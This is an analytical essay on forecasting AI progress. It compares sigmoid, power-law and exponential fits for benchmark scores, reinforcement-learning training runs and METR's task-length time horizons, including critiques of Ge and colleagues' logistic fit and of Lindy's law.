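The Delphi forecast extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in compute to a model that scored 25.9%. The plain sigmoid predicted a score 12 points too low even when it was fitted to models up to 10^22 FLOP, but its prediction was too high when it was fitted to only the three smallest models. On Qwen2.5, it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. The size and direction of its errors depended on small differences between scores near zero, as expected from the calculation at the start of this section.

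A plain sigmoid is easy to beat on these tasks, but van Adrichem and colleagues also tested stronger baselines. One predicted the loss on the written solutions, then predicted accuracy from that loss. It gave an almost flat line near zero because the second step was again a sigmoid fitted to near-zero scores. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed that step, but small errors in the predicted loss still led to large errors in the predicted accuracy. Another baseline, which counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, generally gave better forecasts than the plain sigmoid but worse ones than averaging the truncation and masking forecasts.

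Not every way of making a test easier is useful. Suppose the hint simply replaces the model's answer with the correct one, with probability H. Then

hinted score = H + (1 − H) × unhinted score

All models that score zero without the hint get the same score with it, so the hinted scores can't be used to tell which of these models is closest to solving the task. A hint is useful only if it helps stronger models more than weaker ones, even when both would fail without it.

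On the Delphi models, masking alone predicted too little improvement and truncation alone too much, so averaging them worked partly because their errors cancelled. Logit mixing did not rely on cancelling errors, but its average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when each model size had only one training run instead of up to three. Its ceiling, A, also depends on how well the teacher does, which need not be the limit for larger models working alone. This could matter a lot for a target at 80%, though it matters little for one at 26%. The main comparison left out families whose models all scored zero, so it can't show how often the method would predict a rise that doesn't happen.

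### What a forecaster needs

| Method | Requirements | Increase in compute covered |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | up to 100,000 answers per question and an automatic check | at most about 2.6 times |
| Extra training on the task | model weights and training examples | up to 4 times |
| Slice-and-Sandwich | the probability of each option on each question | roughly 30 times |
| Hinted law | written solutions and many answers at each hint level; for logit mixing, also a teacher and both models' logits | 1,000 times or more |

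A developer with its own series of small models can meet all these requirements, and hints then solve much of the problem on tests with known solutions. They require a moderate amount of computation. On Delphi, truncation and masking each took almost 100,000 answers per trained model, about as many as the repeated-attempts method may need for a single question. Logit mixing took about 240,000. An outsider could run the same tests on openly released models. With a closed model, an outsider could try truncation and masking if the developer sells access, but the developer may not offer a range of sizes trained in the same way.

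Written solutions are harder to obtain for the tests that matter most. Van Adrichem and colleagues had leading models write the solutions for AIME and for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. As with the proxy metrics, this is impossible for problems that no current model can solve, and even people have no solutions to open research problems.

Even with full access, a forecaster may only be able to give a probability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the random numbers that training started from. Larger models succeeded more often. If 30% of training runs reach a score of 90% and the rest stay at zero, the average is 27%, which no single model scores. A smooth curve fitted to such averages can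 predict the average accurately and still be far from the result of the one large run that a developer can afford.

None of these methods work with published scores alone. If those scores are all at chance level, they don't justify predicting that performance will plateau or when it will improve sharply, and a sigmoid fitted to them is little better than a guess.

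## Reinforcement learning runs, where sigmoids fit better than power laws

Next-token training corrects the model after every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives a whole answer a single reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more likely if it did better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%. Scores stuck at chance are less of a problem here because a run starts from a model that already solves some of the problems. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, which may be one reason progress is slow at both ends of the scale.

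Sigmoids have predicted reinforcement learning runs better than power laws when the data extended well past the curve's midpoint. On shorter runs, power laws and straight lines have often done just as well. A fitted ceiling applies only to the model, training method and set of problems used in the run.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems, and every 100 training steps the model answered each of these 16 times. With S for the starting score, their curve for the average pass rate is

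score = S + (A − S)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, in GPU-hours, and M is the value of C at which the run has made half of its total gain. The fits usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the problems, because scores rise almost linearly at first and only later follow the S-curve.

They then fitted the curve to the early part of each run and compared that curve with the rest of the run. The last two columns of the table follow from their published constants.

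| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Checked up to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain at end of fit | Share of total gain at end of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, longest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |

The later scores followed the curves closely, but each run had already made at least 90% of its total gain by the end of the fitted data, so little was left to predict. In the longest run, the curve rises by at most 3 percentage points over the last 50,000 GPU-hours, even if the starting score was zero. These forecasts are good evidence that a sigmoid can locate a ceiling from data well past the midpoint, as the earlier sensitivity calculation also suggests, but they don't show that it could have done so from the first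 tenth of the run.

Three repetitions of the standard run gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same type of curve to the share of training problems that a theorem-proving system has solved. The fits stayed stable without the last 10% to 30% of the data, and dropping a random half of the points changed the fitted ceiling by 1.1%. The researchers still treat the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

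### Why the power law put the ceiling at 100%

Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a limit to the part of the longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. This gave a ceiling of 1.0, but the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the high-compute end, for example between 30,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours.

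Sigmoids fit better because of the curve's shape at low compute. On a logarithmic compute axis, a power law with a limit is steepest at the start, and each equal step to the right brings a smaller gain than the last, by a fixed factor. A sigmoid gets steeper until its midpoint, which was at about 10,900 GPU-hours in this run, so a fit that starts at 1,500 GPU-hours includes a long stretch that no power law of this kind can match.

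One can estimate the size of the effect by drawing a power law through three points on the fitted sigmoid that are equally spaced on the logarithmic axis. Gains and ceilings are given as shares of the run's total gain, so the correct ceiling is 100%.

| Points (GPU-hours) | Gain in first step | Gain in second step | Ceiling of the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500; 8,660; 50,000 | 37% | 53% | none |
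| 5,000; 15,800; 50,000 | 44% | 28% | 140% |
| 30,000; 42,400; 60,000 | 6.2% | 3.8% | 101% |

In the first row, the second gain is larger than the first, so no power law with a ceiling passes through the points. The closest fit is nearly a straight line, which requires a very high ceiling. The published value of 1.0 is probably the highest value allowed. In the third row, all the points are far above the midpoint, where the two formulas nearly coincide.

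Leaving out the early results therefore corrects the power-law fit, but a forecaster who needs a prediction before 30,000 GPU-hours can't leave them out. Data are also scarce, since even this run produced only about 75 evaluations.

The comparison was slightly uneven because the search for the sigmoid's ceiling covered only values between 0.45 and 0.80, which excluded 1.0. The fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside that range, so the restriction probably made no difference here. It could matter more in short runs, where it would hide how poorly the data determine the ceiling.

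Checking a fit at twice the compute is also a weak test of its ceiling. The power law in the second row overestimates the final gain by 40%, but at 100,000 GPU-hours its prediction is too high by only 7% of the total gain, which is at most slightly more than 4 percentage points.

### Power laws and straight lines on shorter runs

A power law did work for Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted the share of wrong answers with

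error = K/C^k

The fits had an R² above 0.99. Constants fitted to models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would improve, and the early part of a run predicted the rest. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models equally well. Larger models had a larger exponent k, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues describe this with

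k = k_max/(1 + N0/N)

where N is the number of parameters and N0 the size at which k is half its maximum. This is itself a logistic curve in the logarithm of model size.

In Tan and colleagues' power law, the error falls towards zero, which implies a ceiling of 100% for every model. That ceiling was clearly wrong for the longest run by Khatri and colleagues. The two results are compatible if Tan and colleagues' runs ended before performance levelled off. They report a nearly constant learning efficiency while performance was rising rapidly, and their best Qwen model reached only about 59%. Their results show that a power law can describe this rise, but are not evidence that performance would keep rising to 100%.

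Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Most runs ended before the plateau, so they considered a fitted ceiling unreliable. For those runs they instead fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which approximates a sigmoid over a short stretch. Only the runs of their 20-million-parameter model were long enough to determine a sigmoid.

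The October 2026 study *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares sigmoid and power-law fits. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, almost twice the compute, so the study tests extrapolation as well as fit. In the table, MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench tests coding, and ACPBench tests planning. The R² values apply only to the first 200 steps.

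| Benchmark | Mathematics run: R² of sigmoid / line | Mathematics run: fitted ceiling | Mixed run: R² of sigmoid / line | Mixed run: fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.982 / 0.975 | 100% | 0.965 / 0.948 | 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.981 / 0.982 | 36.1% | 0.987 / 0.981 | 46.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.942 / 0.920 | 26.2% | 0.962 / 0.973 | 35.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.881 / 0.845 | 100% | 0.873 / 0.857 | 48.5% |
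| ACPBench | 0.861 / 0.851 | 69.3% | 0.926 / 0.934 | 76.2% |

The sigmoid fitted better in seven of the ten cases, but the curve that fitted better often didn't predict later scores more accurately. In the mathematics run, the sigmoid had the higher R² on four of the five benchmarks, yet the straight lines predicted the later scores better. The mixed run began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the overall average, while the straight lines increasingly overestimated them.

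Several of the fitted ceilings mean little. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics run scored 35% at step 200, but its fitted curve had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The ceiling can also depend on the unit of compute. Measuring compute in training steps instead of GPU-hours lowered the mixed run's LiveCodeBench ceiling from 48.5% to 38.0%, although the scores were the same.

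The study also derives both curves from a simplified model of reinforcement learning, in which training shifts probability toward strategies that lead to correct answers. In that model, both curves approximate a limited stretch of a run well, and neither is always better. The derivation helps explain why both fit so well, but it doesn't justify extrapolating either far beyond the data.

### Which choices move the ceiling

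Khatri and colleagues mainly wanted to learn which training methods would still be good with much more compute, and were less interested in forecasting a single run. To compare methods, they had to separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help a run reach it sooner. The table shows the constants for some of their larger runs, each with one change to the standard settings.

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
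|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Smaller batches (512 instead of 768) | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
| Larger batches (2,048) | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer answers raised the ceiling, but runs needed more than four times the compute to reach the midpoint, where half the total gain has been made. According to the fitted curves, the standard run reached its midpoint after about 2,500 GPU-hours, when the run with longer answers had made only about 5% of its own total gain. Anyone who compared the two runs at that point would have chosen the standard settings, despite their lower ceiling.

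The smaller design choices are harder to classify as affecting the ceiling or the speed of improvement. In early experiments with a basic recipe, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO, a popular formula for turning rewards into corrections, with a newer one called CISPO also raised it considerably. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. No reversal changed the ceiling by more than the margin of error. Going back to DAPO mainly slowed improvement, lowering the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77.

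Whether a choice changes the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. Part of the difference between the early experiments and the final recipe may also come from the fits, since many of the early experiments lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, which made their estimated ceilings less certain. The choices that seemed to affect only speed in the final recipe include how to average the corrections, how to scale the rewards, and whether to drop problems the model has already mastered.

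Khatri and colleagues varied the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the total batch size fixed, and found little effect. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tried values from 8 to 2,048 in a study that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, and fitted a separate sigmoid for each value. With few attempts per problem, scores rose quickly and levelled off early, while more attempts kept scores rising for longer. The best scores at different levels of compute therefore lay on different sigmoids. Very large numbers of attempts stopped helping, especially on hard problems. Training on 500 problems instead of 6,000 led to overfitting and an earlier plateau. Cheng and colleagues argue that such saturation is expected as long as the base model and the problems stay the same.

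A sigmoid can't describe a run that collapses, because the curve never falls. Khatri and colleagues' basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the answers were hitting the length limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that sigmoids described most of its reinforcement learning runs, but for the unstable ones the researchers had to use the highest observed score as the ceiling. A run can become unstable even when a sigmoid fits its early part well, so a forecast also depends on the recipe remaining stable.

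### One run's ceiling and the field's

A fitted ceiling applies to one training run, not to everything that reinforcement learning, or AI in general, can achieve on a task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports results from three ways of training the same 14-billion-parameter base model. The mathematics run had a fitted ceiling of 36.1% on AIME 2024. With the 5,000 coding problems added, the same base model scored 46.2% after 200 steps. Training it on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model, without any reinforcement learning, gave 63.0%. On AIME 2025, the fitted ceiling was 26.2%, and the model trained on worked solutions scored 48.7%.

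A better starting model also changes the curve. Shen and colleagues found that models with a lower loss before reinforcement learning scored higher after it, given the same amount of reinforcement learning compute. The rank correlation had a magnitude between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the amount of compute. Models trained on more text beforehand also improved faster. In the 20-million-parameter runs, to which they could fit sigmoids, a lower starting loss went with a higher ceiling. They found a similar pattern for scores and speed in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. A developer who improves the base model therefore starts a new curve and can't predict its ceiling from the old run.

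Even an observed plateau, not just an extrapolated one, may not be final. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose performance had levelled off after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. The table compares two ways of continuing on the same hardware.

| Training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
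| At the plateau | 0 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 attempts per problem | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 123 | 62.9 | 53.5 | 62.8 |
| 512 attempts per problem | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that such plateaus come from the training method and aren't fundamental limits. Their results only partly support this. More attempts restarted progress, but the total gains were only 1.3 points in mathematics, 2.2 in coding and 1.8 on the puzzles, and on some benchmarks neither method brought consistent gains. For this model, the plateau was close to the best that either method achieved.

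Some of the levelling off also comes from how researchers measure performance. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two video games, without language models. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, by counting how often one agent outscored another. The ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line predicted results at up to 100 times the compute. Under the usual Elo formula, if an agent's rating rises this way, its win rate against any fixed opponent follows a logistic curve toward 100%. The win rate levels off because the opponent is fixed, but the rating can keep rising, much as Epoch AI's index can keep rising after models have nearly solved a benchmark.

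Forecasters need to extrapolate language model performance much further than researchers have tested. The direct tests by Khatri and colleagues and in the October 2026 study extended runs to between two and three times the compute used for fitting. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its successive reasoning models o1 and o3. A sigmoid fitted to the older run also assumes that the base model, the problems and the training method stay the same, and OpenAI could have changed all three.

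## A sigmoid fitted to the length of tasks AI can complete

Most of the forecasts so far extrapolated over compute. The best-known chart of recent AI progress instead plots the length of tasks AI models can complete against calendar time. METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, fitted an exponential to this data. In February 2026 three researchers fitted a sigmoid to the same data and concluded that growth had already passed its midpoint. Newer models soon went well beyond the sigmoid's ceiling, though the measurements are too noisy to show exactly how far. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of vertical axis.

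### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so the horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It relies on estimates for the rest.

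Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two horizons give a β of 0.58, so the fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

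METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. With a logarithmic vertical axis, the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) refitted the trend after adding longer tasks and found the same doubling time, 196 days. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is closer to four months.

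Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. If the horizon doubles every seven months from there, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in summer 2029. Doubling every four months would bring that date forward by about two years, to autumn 2027.

Neither calculation uses training compute, so the trend could bend simply because spending slows.

### A midpoint in June 2025

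Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve in calendar time:

horizon = A/(1 + e^(−k × (date − midpoint)))

The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, more than five months before the newest model in the data was released. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but the midpoint of that curve was far in the future.

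The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the midpoint, and two of METR's measurements give a rough estimate of both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured at 50 minutes, was released 102 days before the midpoint, and GPT-5, measured at 2 hours 17 minutes, was released 62 days after it. The logistic curve through these two points is at 103 minutes at the midpoint and levels off at 205 minutes, or about 3.4 hours. A fit to all 15 models will give a somewhat different ceiling.

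The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, so the typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison favours the sigmoid in two ways. Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise this error, whereas METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. The sigmoid also has one more constant, which makes a close fit easier.

Fitting minutes instead of their logarithm also gives the newest models nearly all the influence on the fit. Suppose a curve misses both GPT-5 and GPT-4 by 10%. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so its miss of 13.7 minutes adds 188 to the sum of squared errors. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so its miss of 0.4 minutes adds only 0.16. The same relative error counts more than a thousand times as much for GPT-5, whereas it would count equally for both models in a fit to the logarithm.

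The sigmoid can therefore be badly wrong about older models while adding very little to the fitting error. The curve through the two points above gives GPT-4 a horizon of 1.4 seconds, which is too short by a factor of about 170, but this raises the mean squared error by only about 1. The midpoint depends almost entirely on the models of the final year or so, when the horizon rose by roughly the same number of minutes each month. The nearly straight middle of a sigmoid fits such a steady rise best.

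Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the error comparison is unfair and that they measured only fit error. They wanted to show that the data are compatible with a plateau, and the sigmoid shows this for the newest models in their data. However, it gives little evidence about whether a plateau is likely.

### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also proposed a separate model with a sigmoid for each of two technologies, and its forecast is quite different:

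horizon = G × base × (1 + H × reasoning)

The base term represents a model's ability without reasoning, and the reasoning term represents the improvement from reasoning training. Each term is a logistic function of release date, except that the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. G and H are constants. The idea is that progress from larger models and more data was already slowing when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and that reasoning models kept the total growing.

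The fitted midpoints were 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Its mean squared error was 204, lower than that of METR's exponential but far higher than that of the single sigmoid. The reasoning midpoint is more than six months after the last AI model in the data, so its estimate relies on the lower part of the curve, which does not determine the ceiling.

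To support the general idea, Ge and colleagues prove a result about a simplified model, a product of several equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints. The product grows exponentially until the first midpoint, more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and hardly at all after the last one does. On a logarithmic axis, every sigmoid bends downward throughout, and multiplying sigmoids adds their curves, so the product also bends downward throughout. The simplified model therefore cannot reproduce the faster growth after 2024 on METR's logarithmic chart. The full model can, because it adds 1 to the reasoning term before multiplying.

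Ge and colleagues say that the full model plateaus unless there is another breakthrough, and they leave the likelihood of one to people with knowledge of the field. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and write, "Our goal is not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". It would therefore be unfair to judge either curve as a confident forecast, but both give definite predictions for the following months that can be checked.

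### What later models scored

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, already above the single sigmoid's estimated ceiling of 3.4 hours. One measurement was not enough to show that the sigmoid was wrong, since the upper limit of its confidence interval was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data.

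Two later results are more informative, though METR measured them on the larger set of tasks. GPT-5's horizon is about three hours on that set, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on the old one. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives 4.5 hours. The last two columns of the table extend the two exponential trends from GPT-5's three hours to each model's release date.

| Model | Release | METR's 50% horizon | 95% interval | Adjusted sigmoid ceiling | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every four months |
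|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 4.5 hours | 5.7 hours | 8.4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 4.5 hours | 7.1 hours | 11.9 hours |

Both intervals lie entirely above the sigmoid's ceiling. For Mythos, even METR's seven-month exponential is below the interval. This also counts against the two-sigmoid model, which made nearly the same predictions as that exponential for the first half of 2026. The model underestimated growth even before the plateau it predicted. The four-month trend is inside both intervals.

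### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that length. According to a METR note, the set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. For the strongest models, the assumed formula therefore mostly determines the right-hand side of the logistic curve.

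Failures on very easy tasks can then lengthen the estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Under the logistic formula, success on trivial tasks is almost certain, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% crossing to longer tasks.

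A few tasks can change the estimate as much as the choice of formula does. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Tasks listed as very long are more likely to have overestimated lengths, which raises the estimated horizons of the strongest models.

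Most of the reasonable changes that METR tried shortened recent 50% horizons, which weakens the case that growth has sped up. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. The shorter horizons are much weaker evidence for the sigmoid. METR's lowest combined correction for Opus 4.6, which uses only private tasks and adjusts for errors in their length, gives a horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, still above the sigmoid's adjusted ceiling.

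### Longer tasks and work inside the companies

In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

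These results come after July 2026, when the two-sigmoid and exponential forecasts diverge, and they favour the exponential on checkable tasks. A separate METR investigation at Anthropic also favours the exponential. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that progress there on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

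Horizons estimated from everyday work inside AI companies are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests, and nine minutes at Google. Converting Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons gives estimates 33 and 41 times as long. The essay also argues that the horizon at OpenAI is growing much more slowly than such estimates imply.

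OpenAI's published figures show that the rate of growth depends on the success rate one chooses. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work. For tasks needing four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two values for each month, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these rough horizons:

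| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The horizons are shorter than the tasks used to estimate them, so the exact values are not very reliable, especially at 80%. But the same data could look exponential to someone who plots 50% horizons and nearly flat to someone who plots 80% horizons.

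### METR's case against logistic curves

METR says it did not fit a logistic curve to its trend because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. It also says that the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different fitted ceilings.

The point about ceilings is correct, and the sigmoid with the June 2025 midpoint illustrates it. A model released five days after the last one in the data had a horizon well above that sigmoid's ceiling. But an undetermined ceiling is no evidence that growth will continue. We can't tell from these data when growth will stop, and METR's exponential doesn't include a ceiling.

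### Lindy's law and the 22% figure

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander considers when growth will stop. He lists cases in which forecasters saw a sigmoid too early, starting with the paper by Ge and colleagues. He accepts that every exponential must end, but argues that people who expect this one to end soon need a model of what drives it, including the growth of data centres and improvements in algorithms. Without such a model, he would fall back on Lindy's law, which holds that a process of unknown nature will typically last about as long again as it already has.

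The law follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the life of the trend. Suppose the trend has lasted t years and will last T years in total. The fraction that has passed, t/T, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts more than s further years only if that fraction is smaller than t/(t + s), so

chance of lasting more than s further years = t/(t + s)

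This is a Pareto distribution. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so t is 7. The chance that the era lasts another two years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance that it lasts another seven is 7/14, so the median remaining duration is seven years. The average is infinite because very long durations remain likely enough.

Alexander himself doubts that a Pareto distribution means anything in the case of AI. The choice of starting date is a more concrete problem. He says that t should be measured from the last change in the trend, and METR's trend and Epoch AI's index both appear to have become steeper in 2024. Measured from then, t is about 2, and the chance of a change within another two years is 2/4, or 50%. Both starting dates are defensible, so the method's estimate ranges from 22% to 50%.

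The law also doesn't predict the kind of change. The last change was an acceleration, and the next could be too, so neither percentage is the probability of a plateau.

The present is also probably not a random moment, since people began to argue about this trend because it had lasted long enough to reach impressive levels. Forecasters also know something about its causes. Spending on computing power has grown much faster than the economy, which it can't do indefinitely. Alexander would agree that such knowledge should take precedence, since he recommends Lindy's law only for people who reject every explicit model. Within that limit, the law is a useful check, because a forecaster who expects growth to stop within months needs a reason other than a well-fitting sigmoid.

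### Straight lines and exponentials on different axes

Epoch AI's index, described earlier, rises in a straight line for long stretches, while METR's time horizon rises exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that both show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

The formulas show why. In Epoch AI's index, the score depends on slope × (capability − difficulty). METR's formula is the same logistic curve with

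β × (ln h − ln t)

in that place. The logarithm of the horizon acts as the model's capability, and the logarithm of the human time acts as the task's difficulty. If capability rises by the same amount every year, h is multiplied by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth.

The two scales agree fairly well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, which implies one doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's recent trend. The older line rises 6 points a year, which implies one every 10 months. Lewis finds a similar relation within METR's own data, where each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about 6 percentage points on the whole set of tasks.

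Lewis doubts that hours measure ability in equal steps. In METR's revised results, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If every minute counted equally, the step between them would be larger than all the progress in AI that led to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect people more than AI, because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them. But employers pay for work by the hour, so hours may be the better unit for economic questions.

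Whether a sigmoid's midpoint marks a turning point depends on the vertical axis. On a linear axis in hours, the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted speeds up until June 2025 and then slows down. On a logarithmic axis, growth on the same curve slows from the beginning, with no turning point in June 2025. The claim that progress had passed its turning point therefore applied only to the linear axis. The predicted ceiling did not depend on the axis, and later models disproved it.

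The axis may also make progress appear to speed up in 2024. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than most of its longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer ones separate strong from weak models more sharply. Steady progress would then look faster once models reached them. Many of the newer benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also separate models more sharply, so the speed-ups in the two datasets may not be independent evidence that progress accelerated. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures but not on a fourth, a machine-learning test called WeirdML. That result would fit this explanation, but it would also fit Epoch AI's suggestion that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of test.

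*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, supports the opposite conclusion. It estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI depends on the time humans need, instead of assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

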